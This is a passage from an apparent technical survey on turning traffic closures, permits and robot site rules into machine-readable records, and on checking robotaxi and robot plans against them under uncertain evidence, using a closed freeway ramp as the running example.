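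This order is reasonable because the respondents were thinking about traffic safety and traffic flow. A company running driverless trucks would probably choose a different one, since a truck could drive onto a bridge that can't bear it if the weight limit were missing.

Road operators told Soni and colleagues that they were concentrating on EU regulations about safety-related and real-time traffic information. According to the report, physical signs will remain essential for the foreseeable future because human drivers will share the roads with automated vehicles, detailed digital maps don't cover every road, and work on standards for digital rules is unfinished. Many rules will therefore exist both on a sign and in a record for years to come, and the two can disagree. Each country has to settle the legal question of which one prevails.

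#### American work-zone feeds

The Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx) began as a US Department of Transportation project. It is a common format in which state agencies, cities and toll-road operators can voluntarily publish the location, dates and lane closures of their roadworks.

WZDx is better than many legal databases at showing how certain its data are. One field records whether anyone has confirmed that the work has started, and another records whether someone measured on site where the work zone begins. The effect on traffic can be recorded as "unknown". A robotaxi could use these fields to distinguish a closure that a crew has confirmed from one that is only scheduled.

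But the format describes roadworks rather than legal orders. A feed could report that ramp R was closed tonight without identifying Order 417 or the exception for work vehicles. A robotaxi could avoid most violations by staying out of every reported closure, but a contractor's automated truck would need more information to know whether it was allowed in.

#### Drone zones

Drones have the most developed system of the four. EU law lets each member state define geographical zones where drone flights are forbidden, need authorisation or must meet certain conditions. If a state defines zones for drones' onboard warning systems, it must publish the zones and their period of validity in a common digital format. Many drones sold in the EU must be able to load this data and warn the pilot before a possible breach.

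Much like the ramp R record, the format gives a zone's boundary, hours, restriction and responsible authority. It also gives lower and upper heights, which solve the bridge problem, and can specify how far in advance an operator must apply for authorisation.

The airspace example shows that governments can publish machine-readable no-go rules when the law requires it. City streets are probably harder to describe this way because, unlike airspace zones, they have lanes, turning arrows and parking bays.

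| Feed | Must authorities publish? | Main weakness for a compliance checker |
|---|---|---|
| English D-TROs | Not until legislation is in force | Older orders may stay on paper |
| European road data | Yes, for some kinds of data | Truck restrictions have low priority |
| American work-zone feeds | No | They describe the works, not the legal order |
| EU drone zones | Yes, for zones that onboard systems use | They don't cover a landing site's own rules |

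Even combined, these feeds don't give an operator a complete set of rules, and few figures show what share of the rules each feed covers. A missing record usually means only that nobody has published one.

### Emergency geofencing in California

There is no time to issue a paper order when a fire, crash or police operation closes an area. Since 1 July 2026, emergency officials in California have been able to send a company an "emergency geofencing message" that directs its driverless vehicles to leave or avoid an area. Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* reproduces the statute.

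Officials who can send a message include police officers, firefighters, emergency medical staff and dispatchers. The message must identify a place, by street address, intersection, coordinates or any other customary method, and give an initial duration based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency. The official can send it by any commonly available means of communication.

This flexibility suits a firefighter with a phone, but the company then has to turn a point such as "Fifth and Main" into an area for the record. It has to decide whether to close one block in each direction or three, and the record should keep the official's own words next to the boundary the company drew.

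The statute doesn't require a digital signature either. A prankster could imitate a dispatcher to try to clear a city centre of robotaxis, and the company would have very little time to check the message. When officials give notice that they want to start sending messages, the company has 30 business days to give them everything they need to do so. A sensible company would use that time to agree with them on how to recognise a genuine message.

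#### The two-minute duty

Within two minutes of receiving a message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The deadline applies only to sending the direction, so the company has still met it if a robotaxi then spends ten minutes stuck behind a fire engine.

Summaries tend to blur what must happen within two minutes. *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026), from the San Francisco advocacy group GrowSF, describes a bill that would largely copy California's rules nationwide. According to the summary, the bill requires compliance with geofence requests within two minutes. A copilot working from that description could easily write a rule that every car must be outside the area within 120 seconds.

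A company still can't ignore the stuck car, because the California DMV warns that it may restrict or suspend a company's permit if its vehicles violate a restricted zone. In October, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reported on a separate rule that penalises companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes.

Filling in the "who is bound" field can require reading the statute as well as the regulation. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lists the geofencing duty among requirements for vehicles rated below 10,001 pounds. The statute exempts heavy commercial vehicles from several of its provisions, but not from the geofencing provision. Read literally, that provision also binds the operator of a driverless heavy truck. A record based on the regulation alone would leave those trucks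 out.

#### Two versions of the closure

The California DMV's earlier draft of the regulation, from April 2025, would have needed a different record. It barred driverless vehicles from operating in the area until the agency that sent the message authorised travel again. The message had to include an initial duration, but the closure didn't end when that time ran out.

Commenters objected that this went further than the statute, and the California DMV agreed. Under the adopted rule, the company must direct its vehicles to stay away for the initial duration, or longer if an official extends it.

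Suppose a dispatcher reports a fire at Fifth and Main at 14:00 and asks for 90 minutes:

| Field | April 2025 draft | Adopted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Vehicles may not operate in the area | The company must direct its vehicles to leave or avoid the area |
| Initial duration | 90 minutes, as an estimate | 90 minutes, which sets the end time |
| End time | Blank until the agency reopens the area | 15:30, unless an official extends it |
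| Reopening message | Essential, with the agency's name | Not needed |
| Extensions | Not needed | Each new end time and who set it |

If the fire is still burning at 15:30 and an official's extension fails to reach the cars, the adopted rule's record reopens the street and a robotaxi may drive up to the fire. The draft's record would keep the street closed in that case, but it would also keep it closed to robotaxis for days if the crew put out the fire in 20 minutes and forgot to tell the companies.

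The adopted rule is easier for companies to work with, and its end time lets them plan routes for later in the afternoon. The end time also makes it more important for cars to have the current version of the rule. A car that has lost its connection shouldn't treat 15:30 as certain, because the company's server may have an extension that the car hasn't received.

Some details still need a decision. The 90 minutes could start when the dispatcher sends the message, when the company receives it, or when the company directs its fleet. The statute lets officials extend a closure but doesn't mention ending one early. The DMV's press release says vehicles may not enter "for the duration of the incident", which is closer to the abandoned draft than to the rule it announces.

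### Who should write the record

At present, driverless-car companies mostly have to make their own records. ISO/TC 204's 2021 paper describes this as a serious barrier, because a country can have thousands of jurisdictions and each developer has to encode the rules of every one it enters. The rules can differ widely. In the paper's example, Pennsylvania allowed delivery robots of up to 550 pounds, while Washington State allowed only 120.

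The strongest reason for authorities to write the records themselves is that they know what they meant by their rules. California's DMV could state whether a "direct route" for a truck is the shortest or the fastest. A company writing the record has to choose a reading, and has an interest in choosing the one that suits its business.

Writing the record could also improve the law. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues, 2026) cites a Utah statute that the state's Supreme Court found "entirely inoperable" because its commands contradicted one another. An official who tried to turn such a text into a record would probably notice the problem and could have the text amended, while a company could only guess what the text required.

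Authorities' data isn't always better, though. Soni and colleagues found that makers of detailed road maps were concerned about the quality and reliability of the digital construction data that road operators supply. An agency may know exactly which ramp it closed and still give coordinates that are 15 metres out. A robotaxi company whose cars carry cameras past the ramp every day may well have the more accurate map.

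A single official record can make errors less likely without reducing the average number of fleets that have the wrong rule. Suppose five companies each have a 2% chance of translating an order wrongly. If they work independently, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one fleet has the wrong rule. If the authority instead writes one record with the same 2% error rate, the chance of any error falls to 2%, but an error affects all five fleets. The average number of fleets with the wrong rule is 0.1 in both cases.

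The official record is still better, because one discrepancy report can correct it for everyone, and the authority can spend five times as long checking it for the same total effort. But some mistakes do more harm when every fleet makes them at once. For example, an incorrect closure record could send all of a city's robotaxis down the same narrow detour.

Official records are also not always clearly distinct from company records. A software supplier may have produced an English council's D-TRO, possibly with the same kind of language model that a robotaxi company would use. ISO/TC 204 expects in its paper that some authorities will never publish their rules centrally and that intermediaries will have to do it for them. It also says that the authority must be able to audit the result. An intermediary's signature proves only who made the record, so the record needs another field to show whether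 the authority has checked it.

Neither kind of record replaces the law. Chaudhri and colleagues treat the written regulation as authoritative and computer versions as supporting material, much as the Department for Transport does with D-TROs. California makes the company responsible for keeping up with changes in the law. The company must also have a process for updating its maps, and that process must consider "reliable public information, when appropriate". A company there can use a public feed, but it can't assume the feed is complete.

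Authorities should probably start with closures, which are short, urgent and similar to one another. Only the authority knows immediately when one changes. Permits are less urgent, and a company can translate its own with a lawyer's help, since it already has the text and no other company's fleet depends on the translation.

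## Checking a planned action before the robot acts

A rule record keeps a robotaxi off a closed ramp only if software compares the record with the car's plan while the car can still do something else. The comparison has six steps:

1. Select the records that apply to this vehicle, place and time, including the permit, and confirm that each one is genuine, in force and fresh.
2. Gather the facts that the records depend on, each with its source and time.
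3. Mark every legal condition as true, false or unknown.
4. Work out what each rule requires, then apply exceptions and the priorities between rules.
5. Allow the action if it is lawful however the unknowns turn out, and forbid it if it is unlawful however they turn out. Otherwise, take a fallback action.
6. Log the records, the facts and the reasons for the result.

The check must use facts that describe the situation at the time of the action. If a car plans at 21:58 to take a ramp it will reach at 22:01, the check should use 22:01.

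Step 1 can fail unnoticed, because a search finds no records both when a street has no restrictions and when its records are missing. *When Does a Cross-Device Run Justify PASS?* (2026), a paper on software testing, sets the rule that an empty set of requirements cannot justify a pass. A robotaxi can't refuse every street without a record, since most streets have none. But if the data feed lists the areas it covers, the car can distinguish a street with no restrictions from one with missing records.

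Step 5 relies on an exact definition of "unknown". *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026), a paper on diagnosing failures in groups of AI agents, provides one. A violation is "supported" if every course of events that fits the evidence breaks the rule, "ruled out" if none does, and unknown if only some do.

### Ramp R at 22:40

At 22:40, a robotaxi travelling at 60 mph is one mile from ramp R, which it plans to take. Its ten-minute-old copy of the closure record is still fresh. The night is clear, and the company has confirmed that its permit covers ramps. The car has detected no closure sign.

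| Condition | Evidence | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The plan puts the car on ramp R | Planned route and map | True |
| The time is between 22:00 and 05:00 | Clock, with arrival at 22:41 | True |
| The closure signs are on display | No report from the road crew, and the ramp is out of camera range | Unknown |
| The car is a work vehicle | Its plate is not on the contractor's full list | False |

The order forbids using the ramp at night when the signs are up, except for work vehicles. It is night and the car is not a work vehicle, but the evidence doesn't establish whether the signs are up. The plan is illegal if they are and legal otherwise, so the result is unknown.

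A careless program would store "no sign detected" as "no sign on display" and return "allowed" here. In *When Does a Cross-Device Run Justify PASS?*, absence counts as evidence only after a complete period of observation. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) similarly requires a checker to establish that its evidence is complete before it gives a definite result. For ramp R, complete evidence requires a clear view of every place where the signs could stand, which no car has from a mile away. The contractor's list, by contrast, is complete, so the absence of the car's number plate from it shows that the car is not a work vehicle.

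A checker can sometimes reach an answer even when a condition is unknown. The closure doesn't apply at 14:00 whether or not the signs are up, and a contractor's truck may use the ramp at 22:40 in either case. A good checker therefore looks only for facts that could change the answer.

The checker also has to evaluate rules together. Suppose the car's position is uncertain, so the next exit could be ramp R or ramp S, and both are known to be closed. Checking each closure separately gives "unknown", because the car might be at the other ramp. But taking the exit is illegal in either case, so the correct result is "forbidden".

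#### Testing the treatment of missing evidence

*Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* also proves a property that developers can use as a test. Removing evidence may change a definite result to "unknown", but must never reverse it. A developer could take a log in which the car detected the closure signs, delete that detection and run the check again. The result should change from "forbidden" to "unknown". The simple defeasible rules for ramp R would fail this test, because without a fact about the signs they no longer forbid the ramp.

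Evidence can also be contradictory. The road crew may report that the signs are up while a car with a clear view sees none. *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures* (2026), which describes checks on robot software, has a separate case, with no verdict, for evidence that doesn't fit any possible state of the system. The car would probably take the same fallback action as for "unknown", but the log should record that the evidence was contradictory, because someone needs to find out which source is wrong.

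Sometimes a result is unknown only because it is too early to tell. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) explain that a monitor observes only the part of a run that has already happened. Under the ramp R record, a car on the ramp at 22:00 has 60 seconds to leave. If it is still there at 30 seconds, it has neither complied nor broken the rule. Better sensors wouldn't settle the result, and the car only needs to keep driving to leave in time.

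### Proceeding, rerouting or asking a person

At 22:40 the robotaxi can take the ramp anyway, stay on the freeway and use a later exit, or ask a remote worker. The best choice depends on how likely the signs are to be up.

Suppose the later exit adds six minutes, asking the remote worker is as bad as one minute of delay, and the worker always finds the right answer. Suppose also that the company considers wrongly entering a closed ramp as bad as 600 minutes of delay. If p is the chance that the signs are up, the average loss in equivalent minutes of delay is 600p for proceeding, 6 for rerouting, and 1 + 6p for asking.

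| Chance that the signs are up | Proceed | Reroute | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | **0.6** | 6 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 300 | 6 | **4.0** |
| 95% | 570 | **6** | 6.7 |

With these invented figures, asking is better than rerouting if the chance is below about 83%. Proceeding is the best option only if the chance is below about one in 600, and a chance that low is implausible on a night with a scheduled closure.

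The figure of 600 minutes also treats a violation as acceptable if the company gains enough from it. Sartor and colleagues list the British penalty for ignoring a traffic sign as £100 and three points on the driver's licence. The points could not be applied to a driverless car, and a company that considered only the fine would take the ramp whenever a detour cost more than the expected fine. If the company instead treats the law as a limit on what the car may do, it has to drop the "proceed" column whenever the result is unknown.

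The car is still a minute from the ramp, so it can send the question and keep both routes open. If its cameras can read the signs from 200 metres, it will have about seven seconds to use the information. If the question is still unresolved at the last point where the car can lawfully stay on the freeway, it should stay on.

The car should ask the remote worker a specific question, such as "Are the closure signs at ramp R up?", so that the worker knows to call the road crew or open a roadside camera. If the car asks "May I proceed?", the worker may guess, especially if they see only the same distant view as the car. Rules also govern the remote worker's role. A California DMV draft extended the requirements for remote assistance during testing to deployed vehicles.

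The fallback action needs a check too, because stopping on the freeway to wait for an answer, for example, would be dangerous and probably illegal. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a system for automated driving, a verifier applies the same criteria to recovery plans as to ordinary ones. Those criteria cover things like collisions and lane keeping rather than traffic law, but the same approach would work for legal rules.

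### Where the check can sit

The software can run the check as early as route planning. It can avoid ramp R for any trip that would reach the ramp after 22:00, which has little downside and leaves plenty of time to choose another exit. But at 21:30 the software can't determine whether the signs will be up at 22:40.

The check can also constrain the motion planner, which chooses the car's path and speed for the next several seconds. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) describes such checks for candidate driving actions, based on Britain's Highway Code. To set the minimum following distance, the software multiplies a base stopping distance by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road and vehicle, and it records a violation if an action would leave a smaller gap. Using only the largest factor is questionable. If poor visibility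 calls for double the distance and a slippery road for triple, the required gap is triple, the same as on a slippery road in perfect visibility.

A separate monitor can check the finished plan. According to Manas and colleagues, many planning systems now include one that tests the planned path against formal rules. If the monitor finds a violation, it rejects the plan or a safety supervisor intervenes. The monitor can be much simpler than the planner, which makes it easier to verify, and it works even if the planner is a neural network that nobody can fully inspect.

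The monitor that Jian and colleagues installed in 20 automated vehicles recorded violations but did not prevent them. It received the positions of the simulated road users directly, so it did not have to detect them. A monitor that could veto actions on an ordinary road would have less reliable information, and its errors would have more serious consequences.

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that a monitor with veto power cut violations from 77% to zero in simulated tests of agents, including one that planned casualty evacuations. Of the episodes in which the monitor blocked an action, 80.5% still ended in a compliant delivery. The rest did not, though in some of them no lawful option existed. The zero applies only to the tested cases, and according to the paper, such results depend on correct rules, trustworthy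 evidence and every consequential action passing through the monitor. For example, the veto won't stop a remote worker's unlawful command if it reaches the steering without going through the monitor.

A veto can stop a car from entering ramp R, but it can't make a robot fulfil a duty, such as pulling over for an ambulance. Duties therefore have to be part of the planner's task. Another reason to combine the three places is that a veto at the start of the ramp may come too late for the car to have a good alternative.

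### Legal rules inside a planner

*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) puts defeasible deontic logic inside a robot's planner. The planner uses a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each possible action, and applies the legal rules to these predictions before the robot moves. Governatori, who also worked on the Queensland overtaking rules, was part of the team.

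In a simulated test, a robot arm pushed a 9-centimetre cube across a grid of nine cells. The centre cell was off limits, and a yellow sign required the cube to visit a check-in cell first. If the cube had stayed out of the centre until it reached the check-in cell, the sign turned green and the cube could enter the centre. Otherwise, the sign turned red and the cube had to stop.

The researchers compared three ways of using the rules, with 400 runs each:

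| Planner | Reached the goal | Obeyed the ban on the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rules | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Adds a cost for each violation | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Discards plans that break the ban | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The planner that weighed violations against progress accepted one if it brought the cube at least half a cell closer to the goal. It broke the ban on ramp R more often than not, which illustrates the danger of allowing that trade-off. The planner that discarded illegal plans did much better but still failed in about a third of runs, mainly because it misjudged where the cube would end up.

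When the researchers gave this planner the cube's true position, compliance with the whole set of rules rose from 64.7% to 93%. Without the true position, adding a 4-centimetre safety margin around the cube raised compliance to 88.7%, and the cube also reached the goal more often. The basic version treated its best estimate of the cube's position as fact. Adding the margin has much the same effect as treating positions close to a boundary as unknown.

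Wrong facts also triggered unnecessary repairs. In the runs of the planner that discarded illegal plans, a rule requiring a cube in the centre to leave took effect 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube wasn't in the centre. A robotaxi that wrongly located itself on a closed ramp could similarly brake or turn off its route for no reason, so a fallback action can itself create a hazard.

Waldner and colleagues also changed the rules during some runs. In 152 of 400 runs, a new rule requiring the cube to return to its starting cell took effect while the cube was in the centre. In 112 of these, the cube had been allowed there until then. The planner moved the cube to a legal cell by the next step in 75% of the 152 runs. Like the cube in those 112 runs, a car on ramp R at 22:00 entered lawfully and now has to leave.

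Compliance also depended heavily on the definition of "in the centre". In the same runs, it was 65.5% if no part of the cube could touch the centre at any time, but 97.8% if only the cube's midpoint counted, and only when the cube was at rest. The ramp R record similarly needs to define whether a car counts as on the ramp when its front bumper crosses the line or only when the whole car is on it.

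The legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, and a car at 60 mph travels less than half a metre in that time. The planner took 12.5 seconds per action, which is far too slow for driving on a road. The log recorded the rule, facts and result for every decision, so the researchers could separate mistakes in perception from mistakes in reasoning.

### Guardrails for a care robot

Robots that work near people also need rules about consent and privacy. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) propose a process for writing such rules and enforcing them as guardrails. The guardrails monitor a robot while it operates and limit what it can do. Each rule names an event and a response, often with a deadline, and lists any exceptions after the word "unless". The guardrails are separate from the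 robot's main software, so its operator can change a rule without retraining the robot.

One example is a robot that helps a person at home. One rule requires it to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires it to call within four minutes if the person is on the floor, unless the person does not assent. In that case, the robot must not call during those four minutes.

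The rules conflict if the person falls and refuses help, and a smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The alarm requires a call by the third minute, but the refusal blocks calls until the fourth. Software that compares pairs of rules can find this conflict before anyone deploys the robot. The researchers resolve it by shortening the ban on calls to one minute.

A more serious fault is that the original rule treats silence as refusal, so it would leave an unconscious person, who can't assent, on the floor without help. In the terms of the ramp R check, the rule turns "unknown" into "false". Calinescu and colleagues correct this by applying the ban only if the person is responsive, which the robot must be able to detect. But they then describe the guardrail as blocking the call unless the person assents, which would bring the fault back. This is probably an error in the description, but in the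 code it could be fatal. Their paper is a survey with a worked example and doesn't measure how often a robot with these guardrails complies.

### Site instructions and authorization

An earlier system, *SayComply* (Ginting, Kim and colleagues, 2024), gave a robot its site rules in ordinary language, using a database of 62 manuals, instructions and other files. A language model used the relevant files to plan the robot's tasks or to refuse requests that broke the rules.

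In simulation, SayComply produced compliant plans for 91.4% of 70 requests, compared with 72.9% for standard retrieval and 32.9% for a version that had only maps and other information about the surroundings. Most of the improvement came from finding the right documents. The remaining errors included misread tables.

The researchers also tried 15 requests on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, after walking it around an office while describing the site's rules aloud. They report that the robot completed requests that required following the rules, but they give no compliance rate for these trials. In simulation, about one plan in twelve was not compliant. The same language model wrote the plan and checked whether the request was allowed, so a separate monitor would be a sensible addition.

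Some later work on robots that retrieve information addresses other problems. *Retrieval-Augmented Robots via Retrieve-Reason-Act* (Temiraliev, Yang and Zhang, 2026) classes SayComply as a way to retrieve constraints. Its own system retrieves illustrated furniture manuals, because written constraints, such as a rule against entering a room, don't show a robot how to fit a dowel.

Under ARC, Eide and Holt's proposal for authorizing one robot for one class of task at one site, a robot may not do a task unless it has a grant. If the check can't find a valid grant, the robot must not start. This default is the opposite of the one for closure orders, where a road is open unless a rule closes it.

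A grant is provisional at first. In the proposal's example, a robot that delivers meals in a care home earns more independence after at least 400 supervised hours, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours and no unresolved serious incident. It must also follow the prescribed fallback procedure at least 98% of the time. In that procedure, the robot secures anything it is holding, announces its status, moves to a safe position, notifies the responsible person and waits.

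The limit is one intervention in 400 hours, and 400 hours is too little data to judge a robot reliably. If interventions are independent, a robot that needs them at twice the permitted rate still has about a 40% chance of passing.

Eide and Holt acknowledge that they chose the thresholds by judgement and have not validated them. Their care-home example uses made-up scores, and ARC has no pilot data. Eide and Holt cite a Google DeepMind test in which every leading AI model broke at least 30% of the physical safety constraints for a particular robot body. This result supports further checks, but the models date from 2025, and the test doesn't show that ARC's checks would work.

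### When rules conflict

Many conflicts have a legal answer that the record can include. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) gives the example of a dashed line that allows overtaking beside an upright sign that forbids it. The sign takes priority. The Vienna Convention puts an officer's directions above traffic lights, signs and markings. If an officer waves a robotaxi through a red light, obeying is lawful, and the log shouldn't record a violation.

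It is difficult to decide whether the person in the road is an officer. If the car can't tell, it should stay at the light and call a remote worker, since wrongly entering on red could cause a crash. Officials may also take full control of the car. CDLLife, a trucking news site, reports that California requires companies to provide access to manual override systems. A checker shouldn't block a firefighter from moving the car.

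#### The solid line and the stalled van

A harder case is a van that has broken down in a lane with a solid line on one side and a pavement on the other. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) describes how a person would wait a while, check the opposite lane and drive around the van. This breaks the rule against crossing the solid line, but the paper notes that no one would blame the driver. It proposes letting automated cars relax the rule in such situations, though an engineer would still have to decide how long the car should wait.

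*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) starts from the wording of the law. If the law lets drivers cross the line to avoid an obstruction, the car may treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and pass it when it is reasonably safe. If the law has no such exception, the car must stay behind the line unless a collision is imminent, and the company should ask the regulator to change the rule. Under this approach, the car could wait behind the double-parked vehicle for an hour and delay everyone behind it, but the authority that made the rule still decides whether to permit the manoeuvre.

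An imminent collision can justify breaking a traffic rule. D'Amato and colleagues rank the duty of care to every road user first, avoiding harm second and the traffic code third. A car may cross a line the traffic code forbids it to cross if it has no lawful way to avoid a child, but it may not swerve into a cyclist.

This ranking draws on the necessity defence in American law. In Florida, for example, the danger must be real and imminent, the defendant must not have caused it intentionally, and there must be no reasonable alternative. The harm avoided must also outweigh the harm caused. In a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, a California judge wrote that no one has to bleed to death to obey the Vehicle Code.

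Missing evidence limits the defence. D'Amato and colleagues warn that a car that changes lanes into an area it can't see may be negligent, because it can't know what harm it will cause. Avoiding the child in front may justify leaving the lane, but only if the car can see the area it is moving into.

### Ranked rules or case-by-case judgement

A rulebook ranks rules in advance. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies such a ranking to motion planning. The planner first minimises violations of the most important rule, then uses the next rule to choose among the remaining plans, and so on.

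Strict ranking can give odd results when violations are measured as distances. Suppose a rulebook ranks keeping one metre from parked cars above staying inside a solid line. One plan stays in the lane but passes a parked car at 95 centimetres. Another keeps the full metre but crosses the line by half a metre. The planner must choose the second plan, even though the first is only five centimetres too close to the car.

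A single ranking of rules may not suit every road. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for automated driving, groups rules and lets the groups' priorities differ between scenarios. At a busy junction, predictable behaviour matters more because hesitation can confuse other drivers. The car must therefore reliably identify which scenario it is in. Uncertain outcomes complicate the ranking further, and *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) addresses that problem.

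Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, prefer case-by-case judgement guided by an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores possible actions by what society values, with safety first. Governments would define the formula with help from the public, and the car would choose the action with the best score. A goal function could easily rule out the half-metre crossing, because five centimetres of clearance would add very little to the score.

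The weakness of a goal function is that its result depends on many weights and predictions at once. After a crash, an investigator could see that one action scored 0.71 and another 0.69 but struggle to tell which rule had taken priority. This is easier to determine with a rulebook. Reed and colleagues argued that using automated vehicles on public roads would remain unrealistic without goal functions, but robotaxi services have since spread without them. The researchers were right, though, that without public guidance manufacturers would make these choices.

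Ranked rules are the better starting point for a compliance checker because a regulator can read the order and object to it. The planner can make finer trade-offs, as long as it chooses only among plans that the law treats as equally acceptable.

### Should a robot ever break a rule?

The best argument for sometimes letting a machine break a rule is that following it strictly can injure someone. Reed and colleagues reviewed responses to a British consultation that asked whether automated vehicles should ever speed or mount the kerb. Most respondents accepted mounting the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision, and a small majority accepted it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass. Only about a third accepted doing so to keep traffic moving. The 178 respondents included many companies and transport bodies, so this wasn't a poll of the public.

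Respondents also disagreed about speeding. Some would allow it for 5 or 10 seconds to finish overtaking before oncoming traffic arrived. Others replied that a car should never start a manoeuvre that might require speeding, and that any tolerance would become the new limit. The argument against starting such a manoeuvre is persuasive for planned overtaking, but it doesn't help when another driver creates the danger.

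D'Amato and colleagues also argue that automated cars should follow the traffic code because lawmakers could then change how the cars drive by changing the code. If a city lowered the speed limit near a school, every such car would slow down, which rarely happens with human drivers.

False alarms are another reason for caution. Suppose that in a million miles, a car needs to cross a solid line once but wrongly detects such an emergency ten times. Ten of its eleven crossings would be unjustified, even though its rule for emergencies was sensible. A company should therefore measure false alarms before it allows an emergency exception, and the car should still check that the other lane is clear.

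*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) considers a passenger who orders a robotaxi to make an illegal U-turn on an empty street. The paper would have the taxi refuse and explain why. It would still let people override a refusal based on illegality if they have the authority, understand the violation and accept liability, provided the override does not endanger others.

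Letting the passenger override a rule works poorly for a public robotaxi. A passenger can't easily judge whether a U-turn endangers a cyclist approaching from behind, and in California a police notice about the violation goes to the manufacturer. If the passenger needs a hospital, a remote worker can call an ambulance or find a faster lawful route. An override makes more sense for a trained site manager who knows the robot and has authority over the rule.

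## Legal conditions that sensors cannot settle

In the check for ramp R at 22:40, only one legal condition stayed unknown: whether the closure signs were up. A closer view might settle it, but many other legal conditions would stay unknown even with perfect cameras. The gaps are of four kinds:

| Kind of gap | Traffic example | Robot example | Would better sensors help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact with no visible sign | A robotaxi company's permit lapsed at midnight | A care home has withdrawn a robot's permission to carry medicine | No |
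| A visible fact that is hard to detect | Cones or a temporary sign close a lane | A strip of tape closes part of a warehouse floor | Yes |
| A vague term | A permit excludes "heavy fog" | A robot must leave people "reasonable" room in a corridor | Only with measurement |
| A purpose or status | A pickup is a work vehicle, or a person waving is a police officer | The person giving a robot orders is a nurse and not a visitor | Sometimes |

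One condition can have several gaps. "Work vehicle", for example, is vague as well as dependent on a purpose.

The simplest conditions that sensors cannot settle are facts with no visible sign. When a permit lapses, for example, the street and the car look the same as before, so only a record can show the change.

### Cones and temporary signs

Software still detects parts of roadworks poorly, even though roadworks are easy to see. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (Martinez-Sanchez, Maquiling and colleagues, 2026) describes a low-cost camera system that recognises work zones and reads their temporary speed limits. On 490 video sequences, the system detected 96.5% of the work zones, but nearly a third of its detections were false.

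Reading the signs was much harder, and the system recognised only 21 of 39 speed signs (54%) in about 35 minutes of driving. It never misread a number, and it reported only one sign that wasn't there. The system is designed to avoid false reports, so it accepts a sign only after tracking it for at least 15 frames, about a second, and reading the same number in at least 80% of them. It therefore discards many signs that it detects only briefly through night rain or heavy fog.

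In nine of the ten test drives, the system still detected the first or second speed sign. This helps in a long work zone that repeats its limit, but a closed ramp may have only one set of signs.

Electronic message boards cause a different problem because their lights flicker too fast for people to notice, but a camera that scans a scene line by line can catch some lines while the lights are off. The system read all three boards that appeared clearly in its images, but it couldn't reliably read the other four, which were blurred or incomplete.

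The software applies a temporary limit only after it detects the sign. If it misses the sign, it keeps the ordinary limit, mistakenly treating "no sign detected" as "no sign on display". The system also reports whether the car is in a work zone, so a checker could treat the limit in a work zone as unknown until the software reads a sign.

Wullrich, Steinke and Goehring (2026), in *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving*, combined a camera with laser sensors on a test car in Berlin. When they accepted nearly every possible match, their image model found about 90% of barriers, cones and marker panels, but up to 6% of detections in some classes were false. When they accepted only confident matches, false detections almost disappeared, but the model found only about 75% of barriers and of one type of panel.

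Most of the objects the detector missed were far away, and the car would probably detect them as it got closer. That may be soon enough to avoid hitting a barrier but too late to choose another exit. Adding many more training images without roadworks improved both sides of the trade-off, cutting false alarms by over 80% and misses by 25%.

The Berlin images contained only 89 cones, because German road crews use cones mainly for short incidents. These incidents are the least likely to be in a published record, so the car has to rely on its sensors in the cases where it has the fewest training examples.

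Even detecting everything in a scene correctly may not be enough to determine which instruction applies. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a set of driving scenes from different countries, includes a Chinese work zone where cones stand beside old lane markings and the car should follow the temporary layout. In an American scene, the car must obey a worker directing traffic.

### What "no sign seen" is worth

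Suppose a detector misses 10% of closures and gives a false alarm on 1% of open ramps. Both figures are invented, and they assume that the car has a clear view of where the signs would stand. If p is the share of ramps that are closed, the chance that a ramp is closed after the car sees no sign is:

> 0.10p / (0.10p + 0.99(1 − p))

The top of the fraction counts closed ramps that the detector missed. The bottom counts all ramps where it saw no sign. For 10,000 ramps, the results are:

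| | No closure on record, 2% closed | Closure on record, 90% closed |
|---|---|---|
| Closed ramps | 200 | 9,000 |
| Closed, but no sign seen | 20 | 900 |
| Open, and no sign seen | 9,702 | 990 |
| Chance of closure after "no sign seen" | **0.2%** | **48%** |
| Chance of closure after "sign seen" | 65% | 99.9% |

The detector is the same in both columns. If it detects no sign and there is no closure record, the risk that the ramp is closed is small, mainly because closures are rare. But if a record makes closure 90% likely, the chance that the ramp is closed is still almost even after the detector finds no sign. The result should then be "unknown", and the car should take a fallback action.

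To lower the chance of closure from 48% to 1%, the detector would have to miss no more than about one closure in 900. If it missed 46% of closures, the rate at which Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues' system missed speed signs, the chance would be 81%.

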